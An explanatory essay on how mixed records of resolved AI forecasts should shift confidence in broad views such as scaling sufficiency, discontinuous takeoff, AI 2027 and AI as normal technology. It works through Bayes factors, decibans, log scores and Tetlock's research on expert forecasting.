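# Updating broad views about AI on a mixed record of resolved predictions

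## Broad views about AI and the narrow questions that test them

A worldview about artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of general claims about how the technology will develop, from which many narrower predictions follow. Someone may hold, for example, that ever larger training runs will produce machines as capable as people, or that AI will spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did. Nobody can check claims this broad directly today, but people can check resolved questions, which are forecasting questions with fixed criteria and known answers, such as whether a model reached a given test score by a given date. Over several years, any broad view that yields definite predictions will have both successes and failures. The problem is how much this mixed record should change confidence in the broad view.

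Supporters and critics tend to count different predictions. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, published a scenario of AI development up to 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) concede in *AI 2027*, a later and more detailed scenario, that the first one got many things wrong, but they call it surprisingly successful overall. They list its hits, including export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs and the rise of chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who hold a rival view, grant in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the technical predictions were "eerily accurate". They add that the predictions about social effects overall did not even get the direction right, a point Kokotajlo has conceded. The two accounts hardly disagree about what happened, but they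 disagree about which part of the record matters.

### Four broad views

A worldview usually contains several general claims, and a given question may bear on only one of them. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three linked claims: AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, this will quickly produce systems far beyond the best humans, and those systems will transform the world very shortly afterwards. A forecast about a mathematics benchmark bears somewhat on the claim about automated AI research but very little on the one about the pace of social change.

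Scaling sufficiency is the thesis that more computation and data, applied to roughly present methods, will produce human-level AI. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* gave the classic statement of the underlying idea in 2020, after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 kept improving with size where many had expected diminishing returns. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate a weak form of the hypothesis from a strong one. In the weak form, a model's error on unseen data follows a power law, falling by about the same proportion with each doubling of training computation. The strong form adds that new cognitive abilities emerge as the error falls. They consider the weak form easy to falsify, since the error could stop falling, but uninteresting by itself. The strong form matters more, but they conclude that no result could refute it in its current form,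 because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

People who believe in scaling therefore have to supply the definite predictions themselves. Todd (2026) reviews his own in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In March 2025 he argued that four drivers would all keep working through 2028: initial training on large bodies of text, reinforcement learning (training by reward), extra computation when answering, and software that lets models act as agents. He also gave figures for where the trend would lead by the end of 2026 if it continued. One could dispute whether all four drivers still count as "roughly present methods" by the standards of 2020.

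Discontinuous takeoff is the thesis that AI capability will jump far above its earlier trend in a short time. Fast growth alone does not qualify. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts the best-known debate about it, between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects such a jump, and Paul Christiano, who mostly does not. As a test, Christiano predicts that world output, which at the time doubled about every 25 years, will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He accepts that AI which improves AI will lead to runaway growth, but not that this growth will be discontinuous, because systems that are mediocre at improving AI will come before systems that are great at it. Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops are not so smooth, because a nuclear pile in which each neutron yields 0.999 new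 ones behaves very differently from one in which it yields 1.001.

Few near-term questions test this thesis, because Yudkowsky and Christiano both expected steady growth for some time and disagreed about how it would end. After months of discussion, they found one question to bet on, which was whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad by a set date. Even on that question, Yudkowsky's probability was only slightly higher than Christiano's.

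*AI 2027* contains far more that can be checked. In its scenario, AI assistance makes a fictional leading company's algorithmic research 50 percent faster by early 2026, and the company's revenue for that year is $35 billion. During 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues named 2027 as the most likely single year, with their median dates somewhat later. They have since revised those dates, most recently in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo and colleagues also explain that the scenario through the end of 2026 rests largely on straight-line extrapolation of computation, algorithms and benchmark scores, and that it becomes much more uncertain after that, when AI begins to speed up AI research. The questions that have resolved so far therefore mainly test the trend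 lines, which many people accept even though they reject the rest of the scenario.

"AI as normal technology" is the view that AI, like electricity or the internet, could be transformative but will take effect slowly and stay open to human control throughout. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) present the view as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat the technology. They expect large economic and social effects to take decades, because new methods have to be turned into products and people then have to adopt them. They wrote the essay to state a worldview and gave no probabilities, but they tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. In a later guide, they identify the core of the view as the long causal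 chain between capability and impact. For that reason, they rejected support from readers who had moved towards the view after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5, and suggested that these readers might not have understood it. The questions that test this view are more about adoption, employment and growth than about test scores.

These four views can overlap, so a person's confidence in them need not add up to 100 percent. Someone can believe in scaling sufficiency and also find *AI 2027* plausible. Someone else can combine scaling sufficiency with the normal-technology view's central causal claim, expecting very capable systems soon but slow effects from them, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that scaling up language models in a laboratory will produce AI that matches top humans across the board. In Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as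 Normal Technology*, a statement that both camps signed, the *AI 2027* side expects progress to be continuous but to accelerate rapidly once AI automates AI research, so *AI 2027* does not describe a discontinuous takeoff in the strict sense. Calculating support for a view requires alternatives that cannot both be true, and the simplest such pair is a thesis and its denial.

### Credence, odds and Bayes' rule

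A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Odds carry the same information as a ratio: a credence of 0.4 in a thesis leaves 0.6 for its denial, so the odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3. The likelihood of an outcome under a view is the probability the view gave, or should have given, to that outcome. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, takes a simple form in odds:

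new odds = old odds × (likelihood under the view ÷ likelihood under its rival)

The ratio in brackets is the Bayes factor. A factor above 1 raises the odds of the view against its rival, a factor below 1 lowers them, and a factor of 1 leaves them unchanged.

One example is whether an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, a question close to the one Yudkowsky and Christiano bet on. Suppose that in 2022 someone had a credence of 0.4 in scaling sufficiency, and judged a gold medal 30 percent likely if the thesis was true and 10 percent likely if it was false. (These figures are invented.) An AI reached that score in July 2025. The Bayes factor is 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3, so the odds move from 2:3 to 6:3 and the credence rises from 0.40 to about 0.67. If no AI had reached the score by the deadline, the factor would have been 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or about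 0.78, and the credence would have fallen to about 0.34.

The possible gain in confidence is much larger than the possible loss, but it is also less likely, so this person can't expect to become more confident just by waiting. Before the answer was known, the overall probability of a yes was 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.18. The average of the two possible later credences, weighted by how likely each was, is 0.18 × 0.667 + 0.82 × 0.341, which comes to 0.40, the same as the starting credence.

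This holds in general. Today's credence must equal the average of the credences one expects to hold after the answer. Yudkowsky calls the rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and derives it in a few lines. The probability of a hypothesis H is the probability that H is true and the evidence E appears, plus the probability that H is true and E does not appear. Rewriting each part gives

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

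and the right-hand side is the expected later credence. The same is true of estimates of a quantity. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) works through an analyst who is unsure of a success rate and whose beliefs center on one half. Two further trials may bring two successes, one or none, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The analyst's best estimate would then become two thirds, one half or one third, and the weighted average is again one half.

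Yudkowsky illustrates a breach of the rule with the witch trials that the confessor Spee observed. An accused woman was considered guilty if she fled, and also if she stayed, because the devil was said to have detained her. Supporters of a view about AI make the same mistake if they would treat a fast year as confirmation and a slow year as the expected pause before a breakthrough. They can catch this by writing down, before a question resolves, what their credence would be after each answer, and checking that if a yes would raise it, a no would lower it.

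The rule also limits how much change a person can expect. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, points out that people should see at most a 50 percent chance that their credence in something will later double, and at most a 10 percent chance that it will grow tenfold. Otherwise those outcomes alone would push their expected future credence above their current credence.

The direction of a change can still be predictable. Carlsmith gives a case in which someone has a credence of 42 percent in an AI catastrophe and an 80 percent chance of moving upwards when the next model arrives. An 80 percent chance of rising to 50 percent and a 20 percent chance of falling to 10 percent would average to 42 percent. Credence in a discontinuous takeoff tends to follow the opposite pattern. It should fall slightly each year without a jump, and a small chance of a very large rise balances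 these frequent small falls. A long drift in one direction is therefore not in itself an error or proof of bias, as *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* argues.

The average has to cover the possibility that the view is wrong. Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* gives an example in which two rival models each start with a credence of 0.50. The first model's expected credence after the data is 0.60 if it is true and 0.40 if the second model is true. A committed supporter who considers only the case where the view is right will expect the data to favor it, but that expectation is not evidence for the view.

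### Why a count of hits is not enough

Seven correct predictions out of ten can count for or against a view, depending on the probabilities that the view and its rivals implied. Suppose the view implied that each of the ten events was 90 percent likely, and a rival implied 70 percent. The view's holders should have expected about nine correct predictions and the rival's holders about seven, so the record favors the rival. If the view implied 70 percent for each event and the rival 30 percent, the same record favors the view. If both implied 70 percent for each event, the record leaves the odds between them unchanged.

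Easy questions inflate a count of correct predictions, because people would get them right whatever their view of AI. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) is the *AI 2027* team's check of its own mixed record. It marks one passage about how companies train models to follow written rules as correct, but adds that the passage was already true at publication and "an easy one".

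Harder predictions can also fail to distinguish between two views if both sides make them. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of the *AI 2027* and normal-technology camps looked for strong disagreements about the near term but found none, Kapoor and colleagues report. Both camps thought that most existing benchmarks would soon saturate, meaning that AI would match or beat human experts on them. When a benchmark saturates, both camps will have predicted it correctly, so the odds between their views barely change.

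A prediction that both camps got wrong also gives little reason to prefer either. Both expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In September 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, and in November a mathematician working with Anthropic's model Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. The prediction may therefore have proved wrong, depending on whether mathematics counts as science here and how independent the systems were.

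A single question on which people sharply disagreed can outweigh many of these. Williams reports that in a 2022 tournament, a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave an olympiad gold medal by 2025 only a 2.3 percent chance. Anyone who had given it 23 percent would have gained a Bayes factor of 10 over them. But both forecasts would count as misses in a tally that requires a forecast to give the actual outcome more than 50 percent. So would the forecast of the imagined believer in scaling above, who gave the gold medal 30 percent, even though the result should have raised that believer's credence in the thesis from 0.40 to 0.67.

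A count of hits and misses also ignores the direction of each miss. Todd reviews five formal forecasts, and the results fell within his stated range for three of them and outside it for two. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 percent by September. His forecast for a programming benchmark was also much too low. Both misses support the view that the drivers of progress would keep working, because someone who expected those drivers to stall would have forecast even lower scores.

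## Combining hits and misses with Bayes factors

Each resolved question multiplies the odds between two views by its Bayes factor, so a whole record multiplies them by the product of the factors. In the olympiad example, the gold medal had a factor of 3 and moved the odds of scaling sufficiency from 2:3 to 2:1. If a second question then resolves in a way that was half as likely under the thesis as under its denial, its factor is 0.5 and the odds fall to 1:1. Multiplying the two factors first gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which also takes the odds from 2:3 to 1:1.

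### The product rule and the weight of evidence

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability. Under a view V, the probability of two outcomes E₁ and E₂ is

P(E₁ and E₂ given V) = P(E₁ given V) × P(E₂ given V and E₁)

Writing the same line for the rival view and dividing the first by the second gives

factor for both outcomes = factor for E₁ × factor for E₂ given E₁

A third outcome adds a third term, conditional on the first two, and so on for as many questions as have resolved.

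In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), the statistician I. J. Good illustrates the rule with a die that is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. A six has a factor of (1/3) ÷ (1/6) = 2 in favor of loading. Any other number has a factor of (2/3) ÷ (5/6) = 0.8. Multiplying the factors for one six and three other numbers gives 2 × 0.8³, or about 1.02, so the odds hardly change even though three of the four throws counted against loading.

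Products of many factors are awkward to follow, and logarithms turn them into sums. Good calls the logarithm of the Bayes factor the weight of evidence, so that

new log odds = old log odds + weight of evidence

He derives the logarithm from the properties people would want such a measure to have. The weight that evidence lends to a hypothesis should depend only on how probable the evidence was if the hypothesis is true and how probable it was if the hypothesis is false. The final probability should depend only on that weight and the initial probability. These requirements make the weight a function of the Bayes factor. If weights must also add up, that function has to be the logarithm, and only the unit is left to choose.

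This section measures evidence in decibans. Alan Turing used Bayes factors at Bletchley Park to break the German naval Enigma cipher. He called the unit for their base-10 logarithms the ban, after Banbury, the town where the sheets used in the work were printed. A deciban is a tenth of a ban, so a Bayes factor of 10 is 10 decibans, a factor of 2 is about 3, and a factor of 1 is 0. Good considers one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, to be roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

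The words "given E₁" in the rule matter because multiplying the separate factors of two questions is correct only if the answers are independent under each of the two views. The extreme case of dependence is using the same evidence twice. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, points out that the evidence has zero weight the second time, because both hypotheses give it a probability of 1 once it is known. His example is a juror who holds it against the accused that he is on trial, although the evidence that put him there will come up again in the trial. Similarly, someone whose credence in scaling sufficiency rose in 2020 because of GPT-3 can't start from that raised credence and then count GPT-3 among the thesis's successes.

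### Six questions and two views

Suppose two views, A and B, each gave probabilities for six yes-or-no questions. The first four resolved yes and the last two no. (All the figures are invented, and for now the questions are independent under each view.)

| Question | A's probability of yes | B's probability of yes | Answer | A's likelihood | B's likelihood | Bayes factor (A ÷ B) | Weight in decibans |
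|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | yes | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.13 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | yes | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2.00 | +3.0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | yes | 0.70 | 0.30 | 2.33 | +3.7 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | yes | 0.60 | 0.45 | 1.33 | +1.2 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.55 | no | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.22 | −6.5 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.40 | no | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −3.0 |
| All six | | | | 0.00907 | 0.01166 | 0.78 | −1.1 |

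A was on the right side of 50 percent for four of the six questions, and B for only two. But the Bayes factor for the whole record is 7/9, or 0.78, which counts against A. Someone who began with even odds between the two views should now have a credence in A of 7/16, or 44 percent.

Question 1 was a hit for both views, and it moved the odds by only half a deciban. Six such hits would move the odds as much as the single hit on question 2, where B leaned the other way.

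Both views favored the wrong answer to question 5. B gave it 55 percent, leaving 45 percent for the correct answer, while A gave it 90 percent, leaving only 10. The result therefore divided the odds on A by 4.5, almost cancelling A's combined gains from questions 2 and 3. If A had given the wrong answer 80 percent, the Bayes factor for the whole record would have been 14/9, raising credence in A from 50 to 61 percent.

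If A had said 100 percent, its likelihood for question 5 would have been zero, and so would the product for all six questions, however well A did on the others. People who say that something "cannot happen" seldom mean a probability of exactly zero, so anyone scoring their view should give the event a small positive probability. If both views had given zero to what happened, the Bayes factor would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

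Dependence between the questions can change the result considerably. Suppose questions 2 and 3 are about similar benchmarks. After a yes on question 2, B's holders might raise their probability for question 3 from 0.3 to 0.6, while A's holders raise theirs from 0.7 to 0.8. The factor for question 3 is then 1.33, because A's good result on that question largely repeats its good result on question 2. The factor for the whole record falls to 4/9, and the credence in A falls to 31 percent.

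### How much a factor is worth

A record this short can easily favor the wrong view. If A's probabilities were exactly right and the questions independent, the average weight in A's favor over all possible answers would be a little over 5 decibans, a factor of about 3.4, but the record would still favor B in about 19 percent of cases.

Turing found that when the weight of evidence follows a normal distribution, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. Good gives the example of an experiment that yields an average of 16 decibans in favor of the truth, a Bayes factor of 40. There is a 1 in 6 chance that it yields less than 4 decibans, a factor of 2.5, and a 1 in 740 chance that it yields a factor of more than 100 against the truth. So even a fairly large set of informative questions will occasionally mislead everyone who scores it correctly.

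Harold Jeffreys, who developed this way of testing theories in the 1930s, proposed a scale that describes in words how strong the evidence is at different Bayes factors. *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) condensed his scale and offered a modified one.

| Jeffreys's label | Factor | Kass and Raftery's label | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3.2 | Not worth more than a bare mention | 1 to 3 |
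| Substantial | 3.2 to 10 | Positive | 3 to 20 |
| Strong | 10 to 100 | Strong | 20 to 150 |
| Decisive | over 100 | Very strong | over 150 |

These lines are conventions. Jeffreys placed his at half-units of the base-10 logarithm. Kass and Raftery used twice the natural logarithm, because statisticians know that scale from other tests, then rounded the results and raised the threshold for strong evidence to 20. A factor of 15 is strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale but only positive evidence on Kass and Raftery's. Kass and Raftery describe the categories as a rough statement about standards of evidence in science, and note that other settings may need other standards. They cite Evett's argument that forensic evidence alone can be conclusive in a criminal trial only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1.

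The labels also leave out the starting odds. The factor of 3 in the olympiad example is worth no more than a bare mention on Jeffreys's scale, but it raises a credence from 0.40 to 0.67. A factor of 200 is in the top category on both scales, but it would raise a view that started at odds of 1 to 1,000 to a credence of only 0.17. The record in the table favors B by a factor of 9/7, or 1.29, which is worth a bare mention on either scale, so on its own it gives very little reason to prefer B.

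### The same sum as a difference in log scores

Forecasters often see this arithmetic in the form of log scores. A log score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The forecasting site Metaculus uses it to evaluate forecasts, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). In decibans, A's log scores on the six questions total −20.4 and B's total −19.3. The difference, −1.1, equals the total weight of evidence in the table.

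The two figures have to agree. Adding the logarithms of a view's likelihoods gives the logarithm of their product, which is the probability the view gave to the whole record. Subtracting one view's total from the other's therefore gives the logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities, and that ratio is the Bayes factor. (Some authors put a minus sign in front of the log score, so that lower is better.)

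The statistician A. P. Dawid based a general method on sequences of such forecasts, which he named the prequential approach, from "predictive" and "sequential", in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984). A forecaster gives a probability for one outcome, sees the answer, and may use it in the next forecast. Dawid's *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis* shows that the total log score equals the logarithm of the probability given to the whole sequence, however strongly the outcomes depend on one another. This works because each forecast is conditional on all the earlier answers. For the two similar benchmarks, B's holders would have to submit 0.6 for question 3 once they knew the answer to question 2, and the total would then allow for the dependence.

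The log score gives the same total whether someone scores the record all at once or question by question. Some other scores don't, including the Hyvärinen score, which some statisticians use to compare models of continuous quantities. *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score* (2017) explains that this score's total changes when the same observations come in a different order.

Using the comparison doesn't require believing that either view is true, because the Bayes factor measures which of two sets of forecasts did better on the data. Dawid makes this point, as do Kass and Raftery. The Bayes factor can't show that either set did well. Someone who had answered 50 percent to all six questions would have scored −18.1 decibans and beaten both A and B.

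*Comment on Article by Dawid and Musio* (2015) observes that picking whichever view has the higher total amounts to assuming that the two were equally probable at the start. A person who began at odds of 4 to 1 in favor of A should still have a credence of 76 percent in A after this record, even though B has the better log score.

### Numerical outcomes

Many questions about AI have numerical answers, such as a company's revenue or the amount of computation used in the largest training run. For these questions, each view needs to be expressed as a probability density, a curve where the area under any range is the probability that the answer falls in that range. A view's likelihood is the height of its curve at the actual answer, and the Bayes factor between two views is one height divided by the other.

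Suppose A expects a company to earn $80 billion in a given year and B expects $60 billion. Both forecasts are normal (bell-shaped) curves, with a standard deviation of $10 billion for A and $20 billion for B. If the company earns exactly $80 billion, A's density there is 0.040 per billion dollars and B's is 0.012, so the Bayes factor is 3.3 in A's favor. If it earns $70 billion, both central estimates are off by the same amount, but the factor is still 1.4 in A's favor because A's curve is narrower and taller. If it earns $50 billion, the result is three standard deviations below A's estimate but only half a standard deviation below B's, so the factor is about 40 in B's favor.

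A density, unlike a probability, depends on the unit of measurement. If the scorer counts in millions of dollars instead of billions, every density becomes a thousand times smaller, but the ratio between the two views' densities stays the same. A low density is therefore not evidence against a view until someone compares it with a rival's, and a total log score for numerical questions can't be interpreted by itself.

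People often turn such a question into a yes-or-no one, which is simpler but loses information. If the question had been whether revenue would reach $70 billion, a result of $50 billion would have counted as a no. A put the probability of a no at 16 percent and B put it at 69 percent, so the factor against A would have been only 4.4. But the larger factor of 40 depends on the far end of A's curve, which forecasters rarely think about carefully. Somebody who says "about 80, give or take 10" may well not mean that 50 is as unlikely as a bell curve implies, and a curve with thicker tails would give a smaller factor.

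### Does log scoring punish overconfidence too hard?

Question 5 in the table illustrates a possible objection to log scoring, that one bad answer can spoil a good record. The other five questions give a factor of 3.5 in favor of A, which takes even odds to a credence of 78 percent. If A had said 99 percent on question 5, the factor for all six questions would have been 0.078, and the credence in A would have fallen to 7 percent. The penalty for a single answer has no upper limit. The Brier score uses squared errors, which caps the loss on each question, and it puts A slightly ahead of B on the record in the table.

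Such reversals are probably uncommon in long records. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) looked at five years of a Stanford examination in which 1,030 students gave probabilities to the four possible answers of each of 15 questions. Ranking the students by total log score or by total quadratic score (equivalent to the Brier score) gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.991. Reversals are a greater risk when comparing worldviews, since their records usually have few questions and there are only two or three views to compare.

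When revising credences, though, we can't choose the size of the penalty. Bickel notes, following earlier work by Robert Winkler, that the log score is the only one of these rules consistent with using Bayes factors to reweight forecasters. If a no has a probability of 1 percent under A and 45 percent under B, it is 45 times as probable under B, so a no should shift the odds toward B by a factor of 45. A score with a smaller penalty would treat A's holders as if they had made a less confident forecast than they did.

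Supporters of the log score sometimes give a different argument, that it is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. McCutcheon builds on a 1960s proof of this in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*. Under other proper scores, a forecaster can score lower than a rival who gave the true answer a smaller probability, because the scores also depend on how each forecaster divided the remaining probability among the wrong answers. This can only happen when a question has three or more possible answers, because on a yes-or-no question the probability of one answer fixes that of the other. The argument therefore adds little for yes-or-no questions, where the reason to use the log score is its link to the Bayes factor.

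The log score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. It is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). Someone who believes 90 percent but says 99 percent should expect to score about 0.6 decibans lower per question than if they had said 90. Saying 99 percent usually scores slightly better, but the occasional large loss outweighs those gains.

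The objection is more convincing when the stated probability is not what the view implies, perhaps because a forecaster rounded carelessly or a question resolved on a technicality. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, say that other proper scores typically give up some efficiency in return for robustness or easier computation, which could be a fair trade for someone ranking careless forecasters. For revising credences, correcting the likelihoods seems better. Suppose each question has a 5 percent chance of resolving on a technicality, with yes and no then equally likely. Neither answer can then have a probability below 2.5 percent, and A's 99 percent becomes 96.6 percent. The factor against A on question 5 falls from 45 to about 13.

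The scorer has to make this allowance for both views, and before knowing the answer, since otherwise it would only excuse a miss. A broad thesis may also have milder versions that gave less extreme forecasts, in which case its boldest version's mistake counts less against the thesis than against that version.

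## Where a view's probabilities come from

A Bayes factor compares the probabilities that two views gave to what happened, but people who hold a broad view about AI seldom state a probability. They tend to say that something "might" or "could well" happen. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10 percent or as high as 90, depending on the context. Suppose someone wrote that an event might happen, a rival view gave it a 50 percent chance, and it happened. If "might" meant 10 percent, the Bayes factor is 0.2, which counts heavily against the writer's view. If it meant 90 percent, the factor is 1.8, which counts moderately in its favor.

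The safest source is a probability that someone recorded before the question was resolved. If there isn't one, people can estimate how likely an event would be if a given view were right, though they may have to reason from a view they reject. As a last resort, they can reconstruct the probability from old writings, usually when they already know the answer.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

People misremember their own forecasts, and a written record prevents this. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' probabilities for political and economic events. In the review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that many of the experts later claimed to have given the actual outcomes higher probabilities than they had.

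A recorded number is still a person's forecast, though, and most people have some doubt about their own view. Someone who divides their credence between views A and B should state a blend:

stated probability = credence in A × probability under A + credence in B × probability under B

Suppose an event is 90 percent likely under A and 40 percent likely under B, and each view's supporters give it 80 percent credence and the other view 20 percent. A's supporters should then forecast 80 percent, and B's supporters 50 percent. If the event happens, the ratio of those forecasts gives a Bayes factor of 1.6 in favor of A, but the true factor is 0.90 ÷ 0.40, or 2.25. If it doesn't happen, the forecasts give a factor of 0.4, but the true factor is 0.17. In both cases, treating the supporters' forecasts as the views' own probabilities makes the evidence look weaker than it is. Anyone who knows the supporters'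 credences can recover the views' own probabilities from the forecasts. For A, the calculation is (0.80 − 0.2 × 0.40) ÷ 0.8 = 0.90.

In practice the correction may be small. Collins says that Tetlock broke down his experts' predictions and found they had almost always calculated the odds as if their own interpretation of the world were correct. That is a fault in a forecaster, but it brings the stated probability closer to what the view implies.

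A forecaster's other knowledge is a bigger problem, because someone with a poor theory can still forecast well by following the news and checking how often similar events have happened before. *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024) says that a theorist's skill at forecasting "sheds little light" on whether the theory is true. That seems right for a total score across forecasts that drew on many sources. It seems too strong for a single forecast if the theorist explained beforehand how the theory led to the probability.

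### Tetlock's reputational bets

Conditional forecasts avoid the blending problem because they give an event's probability under each view. Tetlock used them in an exercise he called reputational bets. Experts estimated how likely an outcome was if their own understanding of the situation was right, how likely it was if a rival understanding was right, and how confident they were in their own. Once the outcome was known, Tetlock asked again how confident they were and compared the change with the one Bayes' rule required.

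He also sorted the experts by thinking style, using Isaiah Berlin's terms. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many smaller things, distrust grand ideas and combine evidence that may conflict. When a result surprised them, foxes updated their beliefs by about 59 percent of the required amount and hedgehogs by about 19 percent, according to Collins. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs updated in the wrong direction.

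In a hypothetical case, an expert is 70 percent confident in a view that makes an event 20 percent likely, while the rival view makes it 60 percent likely. If the event happens, it multiplies the odds on the expert's view by 1/3, from 7:3 to 7:9, so the expert's confidence should drop to 44 percent. An expert who updated as much as the average fox would end at about 55 percent, and one who updated as much as the average hedgehog at 65 percent.

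An expert who considers their conditional forecasts rough guesses should state less extreme probabilities beforehand, rather than cite that roughness afterward to justify a small update. Discounting the forecasts only after a loss lets the expert's view gain support from good guesses without losing it for bad ones.

Experts whose forecasts failed had other defenses. CXO Advisory, in a summary of the book, lists three: the forecast was wrong only about timing, the predicted event nearly happened, or the forecaster had bad luck. Some said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to be safe than sorry. Others objected that the questions covered too short a period to reveal the long-term trends they believed in. Collins notes that this objection could excuse only a few of them, because the hedgehogs' ideologies differed too much for all of them to be right about the long term. Tetlock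 tried adjusting the scores to allow for several of these excuses, but the hedgehogs still did worse than the foxes.

Some of these defenses are partly reasonable. A near miss is evidence if one view made it more likely than the other did, but the scorer then has to count near misses for both sides. Hardly any of Tetlock's experts offered their rivals the same excuse. A prediction that comes true two years late still failed on the original question, though the later date can be scored as a second question with its own likelihoods.

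Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, checked how much near misses matter by rescoring forecasts as if history had gone differently. Experts had estimated in 1988 and 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 how likely borders were to change. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat well-educated generalists by 0.40 standard deviations, but specialists in borders and secession had no advantage over the generalists they were compared with. Pretending that Iran had acquired nuclear weapons raised the proliferation specialists' lead slightly, to 0.43. Pretending that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had broken away still left the border specialists without a significant lead. Pretending that a nuclear war had broken out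 had a much bigger effect, because the proliferation specialists had considered one less likely than the generalists had and so would have scored worse on that question.

Supporters of long-range forecasting can point to the result on nuclear weapons, and skeptics to the one on borders. Tetlock and colleagues argue that either camp can keep almost any data from settling the dispute, because neither has said in advance how likely it thinks each possible result is or how much each would change its view. They propose that the camps design studies together and agree on those numbers first. In their example, skeptics give a 10 percent chance that experts will lead by more than 0.3 on forecasts over 25 years ahead, and their opponents give 50 percent. A lead that large would favor the opponents by a factor of 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5, and any other result would favor the skeptics by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.5,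 or 1.8.

They also suggest giving each view a full probability curve. Skeptics might expect a lead of zero beyond five years, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while their opponents might expect a lead of 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both curves are normal, the lead of 0.40 on nuclear weapons favors the opponents by a factor of about 800, and the lead of zero on borders favors the skeptics by a factor of less than 4. Nobody had agreed to these curves before the results came in, and skeptics who saw how strongly a large lead would count against them would probably ask for a wider curve. But the two sides would negotiate that before the study, when neither knew which of them the change would help.

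First, each camp would have to explain the other's position to the other's satisfaction. This matters for conditional forecasts because people who reject a view often have a crude idea of what it implies. If supporters of view A think an event is 80 percent likely if A is true, and supporters of view B think it is 30 percent likely if A is true, they should settle that difference before they argue about the result.

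### Reconstructing a likelihood afterwards

For most of the older record on AI, nobody collected forecasts of either kind, so a scorer has to estimate what a view should have implied. *Retrospective forecasting* illustrates how to do this with the Confederacy's chances in the American Civil War on the eve of the Battle of Gettysburg in 1863. The forecaster uses only facts available before the battle, but may use today's understanding of how wars work. The essay argues that people need such estimates to learn from history, because applying Bayes' rule requires the likelihood of past events under each theory. For example, the collapse of the Soviet Union counts in favor of economists who rejected central planning only if their theory made it likely beforehand.

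Someone scoring an old worldview has to exclude today's understanding as well as today's facts. A scorer in 2026 knows that large neural networks trained on text turned out to work. If the scorer lets that knowledge into an account of what a 2008 view implied, the view will seem to have predicted more than it did. The essay also mentions this stricter exercise, as the way to find out what people at the time believed. Old market prices can help, and the essay cites a study that inferred the Confederacy's chances of winning the Civil War from the price of its bonds in Amsterdam.

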